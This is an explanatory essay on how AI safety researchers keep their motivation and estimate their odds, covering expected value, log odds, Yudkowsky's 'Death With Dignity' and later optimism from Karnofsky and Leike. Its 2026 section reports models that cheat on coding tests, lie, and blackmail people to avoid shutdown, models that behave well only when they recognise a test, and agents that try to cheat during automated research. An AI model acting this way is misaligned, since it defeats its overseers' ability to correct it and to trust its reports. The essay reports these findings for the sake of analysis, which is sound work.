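# Hope, morale and honest odds in long-shot AI safety work

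## Long-shot safety plans and the problem of staying motivated

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. One branch, alignment research, looks for ways to build AI systems that reliably do what their builders intend, even when the systems become far more capable than the builders. Opinions differ widely on how hard this is. Some researchers think it is so hard, and the time left so short, that every plan they know of will probably fail, but some of them still work on one of those plans.

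A long-shot plan is a plan for making advanced AI safe that its own informed supporters think will probably fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, sketched one in a September 2021 chat, published that November (MIRI, 2021). He wanted small teams of trusted people inside an AI company to work on machine learning projects that nobody would publish, so that if some unforeseen discovery made alignment easier, a team able to use it would already exist. He regarded such a discovery as a miracle. *What would we do if alignment were futile*, a reply that assumes Yudkowsky's pessimism is correct, gives another example, a massive speed-up of alignment research in a world where current research is nowhere close to a solution.

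### The expected-value case

People usually defend long-shot safety work by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with one chance in a thousand of preventing the deaths of about eight billion people has an expected value of eight million lives. That is 800 times the expected value of a project certain to save ten thousand people, even though the long shot has a 99.9% chance of failing. Counting the generations that would otherwise never be born widens the gap further.

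*Fighting without hope*, a post by a writer who goes by Akash, makes the same argument about a career: even a small probability of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some comparable permanent ruin) can be worth a great deal in expectation. Akash adds the condition that the work must not have an equally small probability of making things worse. If the project above also has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, its expected value is zero, and if that chance is 0.08%, its expected value falls from eight million lives to 1.6 million. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so the error in either guess may well be larger than the difference between them, and then it is unclear whether the expected value is positive or negative. One reader of an April 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate has taken place, thought harm was easier to achieve, since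 a plan that does huge damage takes less skill to devise than one that solves the problem.

Another doubt is about where the probabilities come from. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, another post from that month, wrote that blogs had half persuaded them about AI, and that the right blogs could probably persuade them that climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering was overridingly important. If the stakes are high enough, almost any nonzero probability will justify a life's work, so the expected-value case is only as good as the reasons for the small probability it uses.

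### Why it may fail to motivate

People can accept this arithmetic and still struggle to stay motivated. Akash reports that many people who think their project has a low or very low probability of helping, but is still the right thing to work on, have trouble staying motivated or avoiding burnout. All of the value in the example above comes from the one case in a thousand where the project succeeds. In the other 999, the worker spends years on something that fails, and that is what the worker expects to happen. Multiplying by eight billion doesn't help much either, because human feelings hardly distinguish one very large number from another, a limitation psychologists call scope insensitivity.

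Most demanding work offsets this with signs of progress, but they are scarce in long-shot safety work. MIRI began a new research push in 2017, and more than three years passed before Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that it had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. The most important question is whether a method still works on systems far more capable than any that exist, and its only real test may come when failure is fatal. In the meantime, researchers can see whether an experiment ran or a proof went through, but they have to guess how much either one matters.

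### Credences, odds and bits

A worker's estimate of the odds of success is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. It takes into account everything they think bears on the claim, including the chance that their model of the world is wrong. One commenter on Akash's post put the chance of any kind of success below 1% within their own model, but did not much trust the model, and called that doubt "sort of hope-adjacent". The credence can include this doubt. Suppose a person gives 90% weight to a model that yields 1% and 10% weight to another that yields 20%. Their credence should then be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. This kind of hope is honest as long as the person has a reason for the 20%.

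A person is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often things happen. About one in ten of the claims they give 10% should come true. The outcome of a single plan can't show whether someone is well calibrated, since the plan either works or it doesn't. To find out, a researcher has to make many smaller predictions, for instance about experiments, and compare the stated probabilities with the results.

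Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Some writers put failure first and write the same chance as 9:1. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of success | Odds (success : failure) | Log odds, in bits | Chance after one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% |
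| 1% | 1 : 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 | 66.7% |

Each row is a little over three bits above the previous one. In log odds, raising a chance from 0.1% to 1% is therefore about as large an achievement as raising it from 10% to 50%. But it saves far fewer lives in expectation, because it adds only 0.9 percentage points rather than 40. Progress at very low odds looks respectable when measured in bits, even though it looks negligible in percentage points, which is a large part of why bits appeal to people who think their odds are that low.

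### Three numbers that people run together

"It's hopeless" may refer to the chance that a plan works if people carry it out, the chance that humanity survives, or the difference one person's work makes to either. These can differ widely.

Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of working, and success would guarantee humanity's survival. If the plan fails, humanity still has a 30% chance of surviving, because another effort might succeed or the problem might turn out easier than it looked. Humanity's overall chance is then 5% + 95% × 30%, or 33.5%. If one more researcher raises the plan's chance from 5% to 5.1%, humanity's chance rises to 33.57%. That gain of 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.0045 bits of log-odds, comes to 5.6 million lives in expectation across eight billion people. The work is therefore worth doing even though the plan will probably fail and humanity will probably not survive.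 If humanity had a 98% chance without the plan, the same researcher would add only 0.002 points.

Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, disputes Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chance of survival. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that there is a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the fields devoted to the problem hardly grow and produce no surprising insights. One can agree with him and still expect any particular plan to fail. He also thinks that marginal effort is worth most when things could go many different ways. The last column of the table fits this, since one bit adds about 17 percentage points to a starting chance of 50% but only a tenth of a point to one of 0.1%. But this comparison applies to effort only if a given amount of work adds the same number of bits whatever the starting chance. In the invented example it does not, because the plan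 there is enough by itself, so one researcher contributes more when the outlook without the plan is worse. How much a low chance of survival should discourage anyone therefore depends on whether their work can succeed alone or needs much else to go right.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) writes that any viable plan will probably have several parts that must all succeed, and he thinks it legitimate to pick one and work on it. With four independent parts that each have a 50% chance of success, the plan has about a 6% chance. But someone responsible for one part has a 50% chance of seeing it succeed, which may be much easier to live with.

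### How the question became pressing

Researchers disagreed about the odds before they argued about morale, an argument that took shape around MIRI's late 2021 conversations, a series of discussions between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In MIRI's published transcript of the September chat, somebody asked him how he would redirect the field's researchers, and he answered that he did not "actually see a way out through hard work alone". In the same chat he already spoke of trying to die with more dignity. In a preface he passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that gloom about cooperation between AI developers can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. The series ended in March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), which went back over Yudkowsky's earlier debate with the AI researcher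 Richard Ngo.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published his "Death With Dignity" post, in which he called survival unattainable and proposed a different aim. Several AI labs announced striking results in the same weeks. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* describes people calling to pull "fire alarms", offering advice on coping psychologically with belief in doom, and deciding to enter the field. It also notes that researchers had reached no consensus on the probability of doom, and one commenter described Yudkowsky as a pessimistic outlier even among people who shared much of his outlook. The effect on morale seems to have gone both ways. Some people were joining the field, but Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans will fail. Ladish thought the effect was real but did not claim to know its size,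 and one conversation is not enough to establish it.

The argument has continued since then. A sequel to the *Quick Guide* appeared in April 2025, together with a collection of approaches to confronting doom, and writers on the forum were still linking to Ladish's post in the summer of 2026. MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, but MIRI (2025) describes its later work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. *Have we already lost?* (2026) answers no, but its author found it telling that the question now seemed unavoidable, and had grown more pessimistic about the plan the field was following in 2024. By contrast, Ngo (2026) argued in *What just happened?* that a strong emotional drive to have impact had led people to rationalise the research plans they supported.

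### Psychology, beliefs or goals

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short explanation of Yudkowsky's post, describes a person who cares a great deal about humanity's survival and thinks that nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it. People in this position often do nothing, when they could do whatever has the highest chance, however low. They can avoid this by changing their psychology, their beliefs or their goals.

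Changing one's psychology means becoming someone who works just as hard at a 1% chance of success as at a 60% chance. According to the gloss, this is ideal but, judging by the historical record, really hard. Akash tries to make it easier by separating three things that usually occur together: expecting a plan to work, feeling good about it, and working hard on it. Akash knows people who work hard without expecting success, and sometimes without feeling good about the plan. This is the basis for the view that effort should not depend on the odds.

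Changing one's beliefs means coming to think that the plan has a good chance. But beliefs depend on one another, so someone who talks themselves from 2% up to 30% on a scheme for detecting deceptive AI must also come to think that the detector will work on much stronger systems and that the company will stop when it raises an alarm. Those errors then distort other decisions, such as whether to back anyone else's project. Critics call this kind of hope "hopium", from hope and opium, and suspect it in many people who would deny having changed their beliefs.

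Yudkowsky's solution is to change one's goal from survival, which either happens or doesn't, to raising the log odds of survival, where every small gain counts. This too can mislead. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%. A cautious project would raise it to 2%, while a bold one would be equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.01%. The bold project gives an overall chance of about 5%, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants humanity to survive. Taking the log odds of that overall chance leads to the same choice. But a person who converts each outcome's chance to log odds in bits and then averages them gets −8.2 for the bold project and −5.6 for the cautious one, and wrongly picks the cautious one. According to the gloss, a new goal can change which action looks best, but it does less damage than a false belief.

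Ladish would keep both the goal and the estimate and change what a person focuses on, as a card player who is losing badly thinks about the few draws that could still win and plays for those. The gloss leaves out another option, which is to change the plan. On that view, people do their best work on a route they think has a real chance, so a researcher who cannot believe in the present plan should find one they can believe in. But the researcher may not judge the new plan fairly, having needed it so much.

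## The view that researchers need a path they can believe in

Whole fields, like individual researchers, may need a believable path to success. The argument is that without one, some researchers leave, others never join, and many who stay work without conviction.

Going through the motions is the hardest of these to see from outside. Someone who studies how often chatbots lie, with no idea how the results would help with a system clever enough to notice it is being tested, will probably choose a next experiment that is quick to publish or close to what they did before. A researcher with a path in mind can ask whether the experiment brings the next step closer, and is more likely to notice if the path has failed. This benefit has little to do with morale, and it doesn't require thinking the path is likely to work.

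Even committed pessimists want plans. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's published approach to alignment research because it relied on relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. But according to their colleague Rob Bensinger, they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had stated it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. The plan probably didn't comfort them, since they didn't believe in it, but a written plan is also useful to its critics because they can point to the step they think will fail.

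Recruiters seem to think a believable path helps attract researchers. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027, and that he particularly wanted machine learning researchers who had done little alignment work. Such people have other well-paid options, and a four-year programme is easier to join than a problem nobody knows how to begin. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also offers hope, describing alignment research as badly off track but the problem as solvable. Neither appeal came with a count of the people it persuaded, so they show only what recruiters expected to work.

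People may also leave the field because they expect the current path to succeed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current methods will be enough, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one reader thought Anthropic was doing so well that "the rest of us should go do something else", though he added that it would be terrible if everyone quit. People may therefore stay in the field because they believe their own work could change the outcome, and that belief is weakest when success looks either impossible or assured.

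### James and the climber

The best-known philosophical defence of believing without enough evidence comes from the American philosopher William James. He was replying to William Clifford, an English mathematician who thought it was always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In Clifford's example, a shipowner believes without good reason that his ship is seaworthy. As the University of Notre Dame's *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* recounts, the ship sinks with everyone aboard, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths.

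In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", James defended belief without sufficient evidence, but only when the evidence cannot settle the question, the person finds both alternatives credible and cannot avoid choosing, and something important is at stake. He added that some facts come about only if people believe in them first. In his example, a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because each passenger fears that nobody will back him up. If every passenger trusted the others to rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

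The climber comes from a companion essay, which James reprinted with the lecture in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). A man climbing in the Alps is stuck where the only way out is a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, his nerve holds and he probably makes it. If he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. Waiting for evidence is a mistake here, because only jumping could show whether he can make it, and he grows weaker while he waits.

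### How much belief the argument allows

Suppose the climber has a 40% chance of making the jump if he doubts himself and an 80% chance if he is confident. Either estimate is accurate if he believes it, so the evidence doesn't favor one over the other, and he may as well adopt the one more likely to get him across. But if he becomes certain of success, he is overestimating his chances by 20 percentage points, and James's argument doesn't support that.

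Now suppose that confidence doubles a research plan's chance of success, from 1% to 2%, as it doubled the climber's. If the researcher has to believe the chance is 50% to get this effect, the belief is too high by a factor of 25. James's argument justifies a belief only as far as holding it makes it true, so here it justifies believing in a 2% chance.

The researcher can't settle on 2%, either. Write *b* for the belief and *f*(*b*) for the plan's chance of success when the researcher holds it. A belief is accurate only if *b* = *f*(*b*). If *f*(*b*) = 1% + 0.02 × *b*, believing 50% gives a true chance of 2%, but believing 2% gives only 1.04%. The accurate belief is about 1.02%, so correcting the exaggeration removes nearly all of the gain.

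False confidence can keep a researcher from switching to a better plan. If it raises one plan's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but another plan has a 5% chance, an honest researcher will switch, while one who believes the first plan has a 50% chance will stay with it. False confidence then lowers the chance of success by three percentage points instead of raising it by one. It would also make the researcher less likely to object when a company wants to rely on the plan. The case for false confidence would be hard to answer if the researcher had no other decisions to make, like the climber, who has only one way off the ledge. By the expected-value argument for long shots, an extra percentage point on the survival of eight billion people is worth 80 million lives, which is a lot to give up for an accurate estimate.

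James's argument may apply better to groups than to individuals. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance with ten researchers and an 8% chance with two hundred, and people will join only if they think the chance is at least 5%. If everyone expects 1%, nobody joins and the chance stays at 1%, but if everyone expects 8%, they join and it rises to 8%. A founder can therefore honestly say that the plan has an 8% chance if enough people join, and saying so may help recruit them. Announcing 50% would also fill the team, but the chance would still be 8%, and the recruits would have turned down other work because of false information.

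Believing in a plan can help only with the parts that depend on effort or on how many people join. Confidence in a method for detecting deception won't affect whether it works on a system much cleverer than its designers. Whether confidence even raises effort is an empirical question, and the experiments are a better guide to it than James.

### Hope that rests on evidence

Someone who thinks the evidence already supports a path doesn't need James's argument. Karnofsky has described several such paths. One, which he calls digital neuroscience, is to read an AI system's internal workings well enough to tell what it is trying to do. Another is to build systems with deliberate limits, for example by training them to imitate what a person would do rather than to get results by any means, and then use them for safety research. He also hopes that AI systems can criticise and audit one another.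 He guessed that if transformative AI is less than a decade away, researchers have about an even chance of learning to tell from a system's internals whether it is being deceptive. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

In *Success without dignity*, he claimed a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding a takeover, by which he meant more than 10%. One of his reasons was that companies at the time trained models mostly to predict human text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its behaviour and may learn to deceive whoever gives them. He guessed that this balance would get worse, but he thought each of the usual arguments for hopelessness was less than 50% likely to be right. He also granted that many people would find his picture "vague, wishful and wildly unrealistic", and that they might be right.

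One reader objected that only the work on reading systems' internals had made any progress, and that the other hopes needed people to do things that hardly anybody was doing, while the leading companies pushed the other way. Karnofsky replied that confidence above 90% needs a strong base rate from similar cases, and that none exists here. He added that civilisation had survived many past dangers that people had worried about without seeing a clear way to deal with them. Another reader did not find this compelling, because the next century will be unprecedented whatever happens. This second reader preferred a different commenter's argument, that in such strange times nobody's model is reliable enough to make doom nearly certain. But in most of the futures where he expected things to go well, he was deeply confused about the world now, and he found it hard to plan around those futures. This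 matters for morale because doubting one's own model can make survival seem more likely without giving anybody a path to work on.

Leike offered a specific path in December 2022, while at OpenAI, when he gave five reasons for optimism about alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* preserves the opening of his essay. He thought AI had developed in a direction that made alignment easier, because language models learn a lot about human values from text, while the game-playing systems people had expected would not have. His team also had a modest goal, to align a system just capable enough to do alignment research better than people, and language models looked likely to become good enough for that. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people could check what such a system did. He also thought researchers could measure their progress and improve step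 by step. He warned that developers should always have to show that a new system is aligned, rather than assume it because earlier ones were.

The weak point is the claim about checking. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leike himself said that the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training, would not scale. He explained that as systems take on harder tasks, people can no longer tell which answer is better. His solution was to have AI systems help with the judging, for example by pointing out a bug, but this helps only if a person can still confirm the bug.

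### What laboratories claimed in 2026

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he described himself as more optimistic about alignment than ever. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning, as Karnofsky had feared, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied. In 2025 Leike was nervous enough about this to write an internal memo. But Anthropic's later models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. One kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to almost nothing after Anthropic added some fairly simple training material.

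He called these audits very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, though when Anthropic removed a dataset that encouraged this in one model, its behaviour improved as well. He thinks the harder problem remains unsolved, because researchers can still read and understand what their models do but will lose that advantage with superhuman ones. His team also spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no reliable way of scoring the answer, and he reported little progress.

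In August 2026 Anthropic announced evidence about one part of the path, using AI systems to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten faults in small language models, one at a time. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score on several public tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid a further test for each fault from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the result on the hidden test. Gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

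The comparison with human researchers is less impressive than it looks. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the human ideas covered. But the people had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and people closed 20%, but the figure for people is an average of six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If that refers to the same score, one person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap on the first try.

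Another trial was closer to Leike's plan because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its usual training. But the agents worked on faults that people had already learned to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test, and that it didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitoring system also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic's blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

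Tests of this kind matter less once nobody can check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which AI systems produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The field would then believe in a path that doesn't work, which could be worse than having no path, because people would go ahead with the next system. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees with Leike that most current models are pretty well aligned but expects the problem to get harder. According to *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, most of the trust people now place in models comes from the models being unable to do much damage. The 2026 results are good evidence that researchers can correct faults they can measure, but weak evidence about systems whose work they can't judge.

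### From evidence to need

When there is a gap like this, a person who wants to keep working may supply the missing confidence herself. Someone who believes because the evidence supports it and someone who believes in order to keep working can reach the same estimate, and the difference shows only when the evidence changes. Suppose a researcher thinks her detector will probably work because it caught 18 of 20 planted lies, and then it fails on a larger model. She replies that the test was unfair, that every method has setbacks, and that nobody would get anywhere if they gave up this early. Each of these may be true, but she has kept the same estimate after losing the evidence for it.

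In practice, speakers mix the two without seeming dishonest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leike called his approach "pretty likely" to work and "really exciting", and added how good it would be if it did. He gave a reason, that judging work is easier than producing it, but a listener can't tell how much of his estimate came from that reason and how much from the excitement. The four-year deadline was similarly ambiguous. Leike said it was meant to be ambitious but achievable, and the interviewer took it as "kind of a best-case scenario", but a newcomer who read only the announcement could easily have taken it for a forecast. Less than a year of the four now remains, and at the start of 2026 Leike still considered the central problem unsolved.

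His record since then counts in his favour. He grew more worried when models began to cheat and lie in early 2025 and more hopeful when later ones improved, as someone following the evidence would. Karnofsky writes in *Success without dignity* that it is nice not to think humanity is doomed, but that this isn't a very big deal to him and he would enjoy working at least as much if he assumed it was. If he is right about himself, his motivation doesn't depend on his hope. But this is his own report, and those who call such hope self-serving think people often don't notice that motive in themselves.

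## The view that one should aim to "die with dignity"

Yudkowsky wrote his April 2022 post for people who no longer believe in any path to success. He said that MIRI had not solved alignment and that he didn't expect anyone else to solve it in time. He had little hope even for the work of Chris Olah, a researcher known for trying to understand what goes on inside AI systems. At best, Yudkowsky thought, it would let somebody at DeepMind warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what they could do about it, and nobody would know, because people can recognize a dangerous system without knowing how to build a safe one. The managers would then go ahead, since the warning was uncertain and their competitors were close behind.

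People who put humanity's chance of survival close to zero find it hard to keep working, because doubling that chance still leaves it close to zero. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a different aim, mainly for its emotional effect, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view it is more dignified to die after somebody warned the managers of an AI project, and they found plausible reasons to continue, than to die when nobody had tried to produce a warning. He likewise didn't regret MIRI's failed attempt, because it would have been much sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough.

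He had been ranking failures this way for months. In the late 2021 conversations, he imagined developers who train an AI system on some tasks and hold others back to check whether it behaves well. He thought it would be undignified to fail by training the system on the held-back tasks too, which makes the check worthless. It would be worse to see the system misbehave on those tasks and carry on anyway, and worse still never to have thought of holding any back. He expected all of these developers to fail, but he could still tell better attempts from worse ones, as could anyone deciding what to do next.

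### Measuring dignity

Yudkowsky defined a project's dignity as the amount by which it raises the log odds that humanity survives, so the term means more than an honourable defeat. One dignity point is one bit, a doubling of the odds. A brave rescue attempt that everybody knows cannot work therefore earns no dignity, but a dull change to a company's security rules may earn some.

Bits also add up. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, ten projects that each double the odds would raise it to about 51%, even though the first would add only a tenth of a percentage point. Yudkowsky accepts that enough dignity would mean survival, but tells readers not to set their hearts on it. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits and bad news to outweigh them. The new goal is meant to be one people can reach. He adds that anyone who wins humanity one dignity point personally dies with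 a hundred.

He describes a bit as doubling humanity's chance of survival, which is slightly loose because a bit doubles the odds. The two are almost the same when the chance is very low, but at 50%, doubling the chance would make survival certain, while doubling the odds would raise the chance to 67%.

Bensinger read the "0%" in the post as a chance so low that nobody could say exactly how low, and one that could rise a lot without reaching 10%. He would not have believed that Yudkowsky meant one in a billion, but one in 100,000 seemed to him a possible reading, though it was much lower than his own estimate. How much a dignity point raises the chance of survival depends heavily on which figure is meant.

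| Starting chance of survival | Gain from one bit, in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 1% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 8 million |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.001 | 80,000 |

Somebody choosing between projects would rank them the same way by dignity as by probability of survival, as long as the starting chance is known and each project leads to a definite new one. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the project that gives the higher chance of survival always adds more bits. From 1%, a project that reaches 1.5% adds about 0.6 bits and one that reaches 2% adds about one.

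### How hard to work

Bits are a poor guide to how much effort a person should make. If a year's work adds one bit whatever the starting chance, it raises the probability of survival about 167 times as much from 50% as from 0.1%. Someone who cared only about dignity points would work equally hard in both situations.

Yudkowsky writes that he fought hardest when survival seemed to have around a 50% chance, and that he partly burned himself out doing so. He now takes some time partly off and tries a little less hard, because he thinks the same effort changes the probability of survival more at some times than at others. He therefore uses probabilities to decide how hard to work, and log odds to stay motivated once he has decided.

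This is a sensible way to spread effort over a life, but it doesn't show how much effort a person owes when the odds are poor. Even at 0.1%, one bit is worth eight million lives in expectation, which would justify a lot of exhaustion by the usual expected-value argument. Yudkowsky gives a more personal reason for easing off: he has already earned plenty of dignity and can be a little kind to himself. He also says that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity.

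Readers disagreed about whether the new goal would motivate them. One commenter wrote that aiming to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and doubted they would fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they actually wanted. Ladish also objected to the name. But another reader said that the post, together with a report on failed alignment strategies, had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem. Bensinger thought that people with the hopeful attitude risk losing touch with reality, while those with the dignified one risk losing motivation, and he advised people to try both and keep whichever worked. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* reports that the number of AI posts on LessWrong rose significantly within two weeks, though the labs' new results may explain part of the increase.

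### Working in the world one expects

Averaging bits can mislead someone who is unsure of the starting chance. Suppose a researcher gives equal weight to two models. In one, alignment is fairly easy and humanity's chance of survival is 50%. In the other, alignment is very hard and the chance is 0.1%. She can take on a project that adds one bit if alignment is easy, or one that adds three bits if it is hard. The second project adds more bits on average, 1.5 against 0.5, but it raises humanity's overall chance by only 0.35 percentage points, while the first raises it by 8.3.

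The easy-world project does more expected good as long as she gives the easy model at least a 4% probability. So even a researcher who is fairly sure that alignment is very hard may do more good by preparing for the case where it isn't. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's post, in which he tells people to go on mentally living in the world they think is real, however sad it is.

Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme that is almost certainly misguided. The reader proposes to act as if it will work, because if it can't, everyone is dead anyway. He answers that this reader has left an uncomfortable world for an imaginary one that is easier to save. The reader then argues more carefully that all the expected value lies in the worlds where the scheme works. This is the researcher's reasoning too, and Yudkowsky has several replies.

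One of Yudkowsky's reasons for not betting everything on a single hoped-for miracle is that he doesn't expect humanity to survive that way. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpected turned out easier than people thought, and because people who had kept a realistic picture were able to use it. Some miracle or other is much more likely than any particular one. If there are twenty independent ways for the problem to turn out easier, each with a 1% chance, there is about an 18% chance that at least one happens, but only a 1% chance of the one a given scheme needs. A team that could exploit any of them, but only half as well, would still do much better than one that had bet everything on a single scheme.

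This argument favours things that are useful in many situations, such as skilled teams, trust, and an accurate understanding of the problem. It doesn't rule out specific bets, because some discoveries are useful only to people who have already spent years on the right subject, and a field with many researchers can cover several subjects. Bensinger suggested both thinking about which miracles are relatively plausible and what early evidence would reveal them, and building teams that could run good experiments for whichever miracle arrived.

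Yudkowsky also warns that people don't stop at one comforting but improbable assumption. Each time they meet another fact that would doom them, they assume it away as well. Suppose a plan needs current training methods to work on much smarter systems, progress to slow down, the leading company to be careful and its rivals to wait. If each assumption has a 30% chance and they are independent, all four hold less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky says that if there were a valid argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. Taken literally, that limit is too strict, since someone who multiplies the chances correctly can make two such assumptions or ten. The combined chance is also higher than simple multiplication suggests when the assumptions support one another. But he thinks people who reason this way usually don't notice that they are doing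 it, let alone keep count.

His other objection is that desperate schemes tend to do harm. People who dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise will dismiss warnings about damage in the same way, and their schemes take resources from more realistic work. They may also underestimate how much they could reduce humanity's chance of survival. For example, someone might give 90% weight to a model in which that chance is 0.1% and 10% weight to one in which it is 50%. A reckless scheme that doubles the chance in the first model and halves it in the second adds 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance and subtracts 2.5. Nearly all of this person's hope depends on their pessimism being mistaken, so they should be especially careful not to damage whatever would help in that case.

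Yudkowsky expects extreme measures to fail too, so he sees no reason to break his ethical principles for them, and he says this makes him relatively safe to be around. He rejects lying to keep people's spirits up for much the same reason.

But the example also supports preparing for cases in which one's pessimism is wrong. Yudkowsky's replies are strong against someone who invents a favourable assumption because their plan needs it, but they don't apply to a researcher who had good reason to give the easy model a 50%, or even a 10%, chance before she had any plan that relied on it. Preparing for that model is part of taking her uncertainty seriously.

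### Does an apparent 40% mean zero?

Yudkowsky's last argument is that a plan in a complicated and untested field that seems at first to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life. Even a plan that seemed sure to work, including to him, might have about a 50% chance. He compares alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, where surprises make things worse much more often than better.

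A simple discount doesn't explain these two figures. If unforeseen problems ruin half of the plans that look certain, and ruin other plans equally often, a plan that looked 40% likely to work should fall to 20%. It falls close to zero only if the discount applies to the odds. A plan that looks 99% likely to work has odds of 99 to 1, so cutting it to 50% divides its odds by 99. Dividing a 40% plan's odds by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%. If "sure to work" meant only 95%, the same method would leave 3.4%.

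The right discount depends on why first estimates are too high. Halving makes sense if the hidden problems are unrelated to the visible ones. But someone who already sees a 60% chance of failure has found serious weaknesses after a short look, and a longer look will probably find more. This is a good reason to cut a 40% estimate by more than half, but not to zero. Yudkowsky gives no record comparing first estimates of plans with their results. Nobody can have such a record for superintelligence, but researchers could check how often smaller experiments succeed when they first seemed to have a 40% chance.

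The rest of the post also suggests that he didn't mean a literal zero. He says humanity would die with even more dignity if people tried a hopeless scheme whose chance looked more like 0.1% than 0%. With eight billion lives at stake, a 0.7% chance of saving them is worth more than 50 million lives in expectation, so rounding it down could rule out some of the most valuable work available. The rule does help someone with a new idea, because a plan that looks fairly promising at first is probably much worse than it looks.

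### What was a joke

The post appeared on April Fools' Day. Near the end, an imagined reader asks whether it is a joke. Yudkowsky replies "of course", then adds that it may be a preview of what he will have to say later. When the reader can't decide which world to live in, Yudkowsky tells them to work out what is true. Many readers were unsure how much of it he meant.

Bensinger settled most of this in a comment he had shown to Yudkowsky and Soares, who he said endorsed it. The jokes were the title, which called death with dignity MIRI's new strategy, and the answer about April Fools' Day. Neither a high probability of doom nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. The rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, though he did not mean some figures, like the 0%, strictly. MIRI had not given up, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and would become more optimistic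 if the situation improved.

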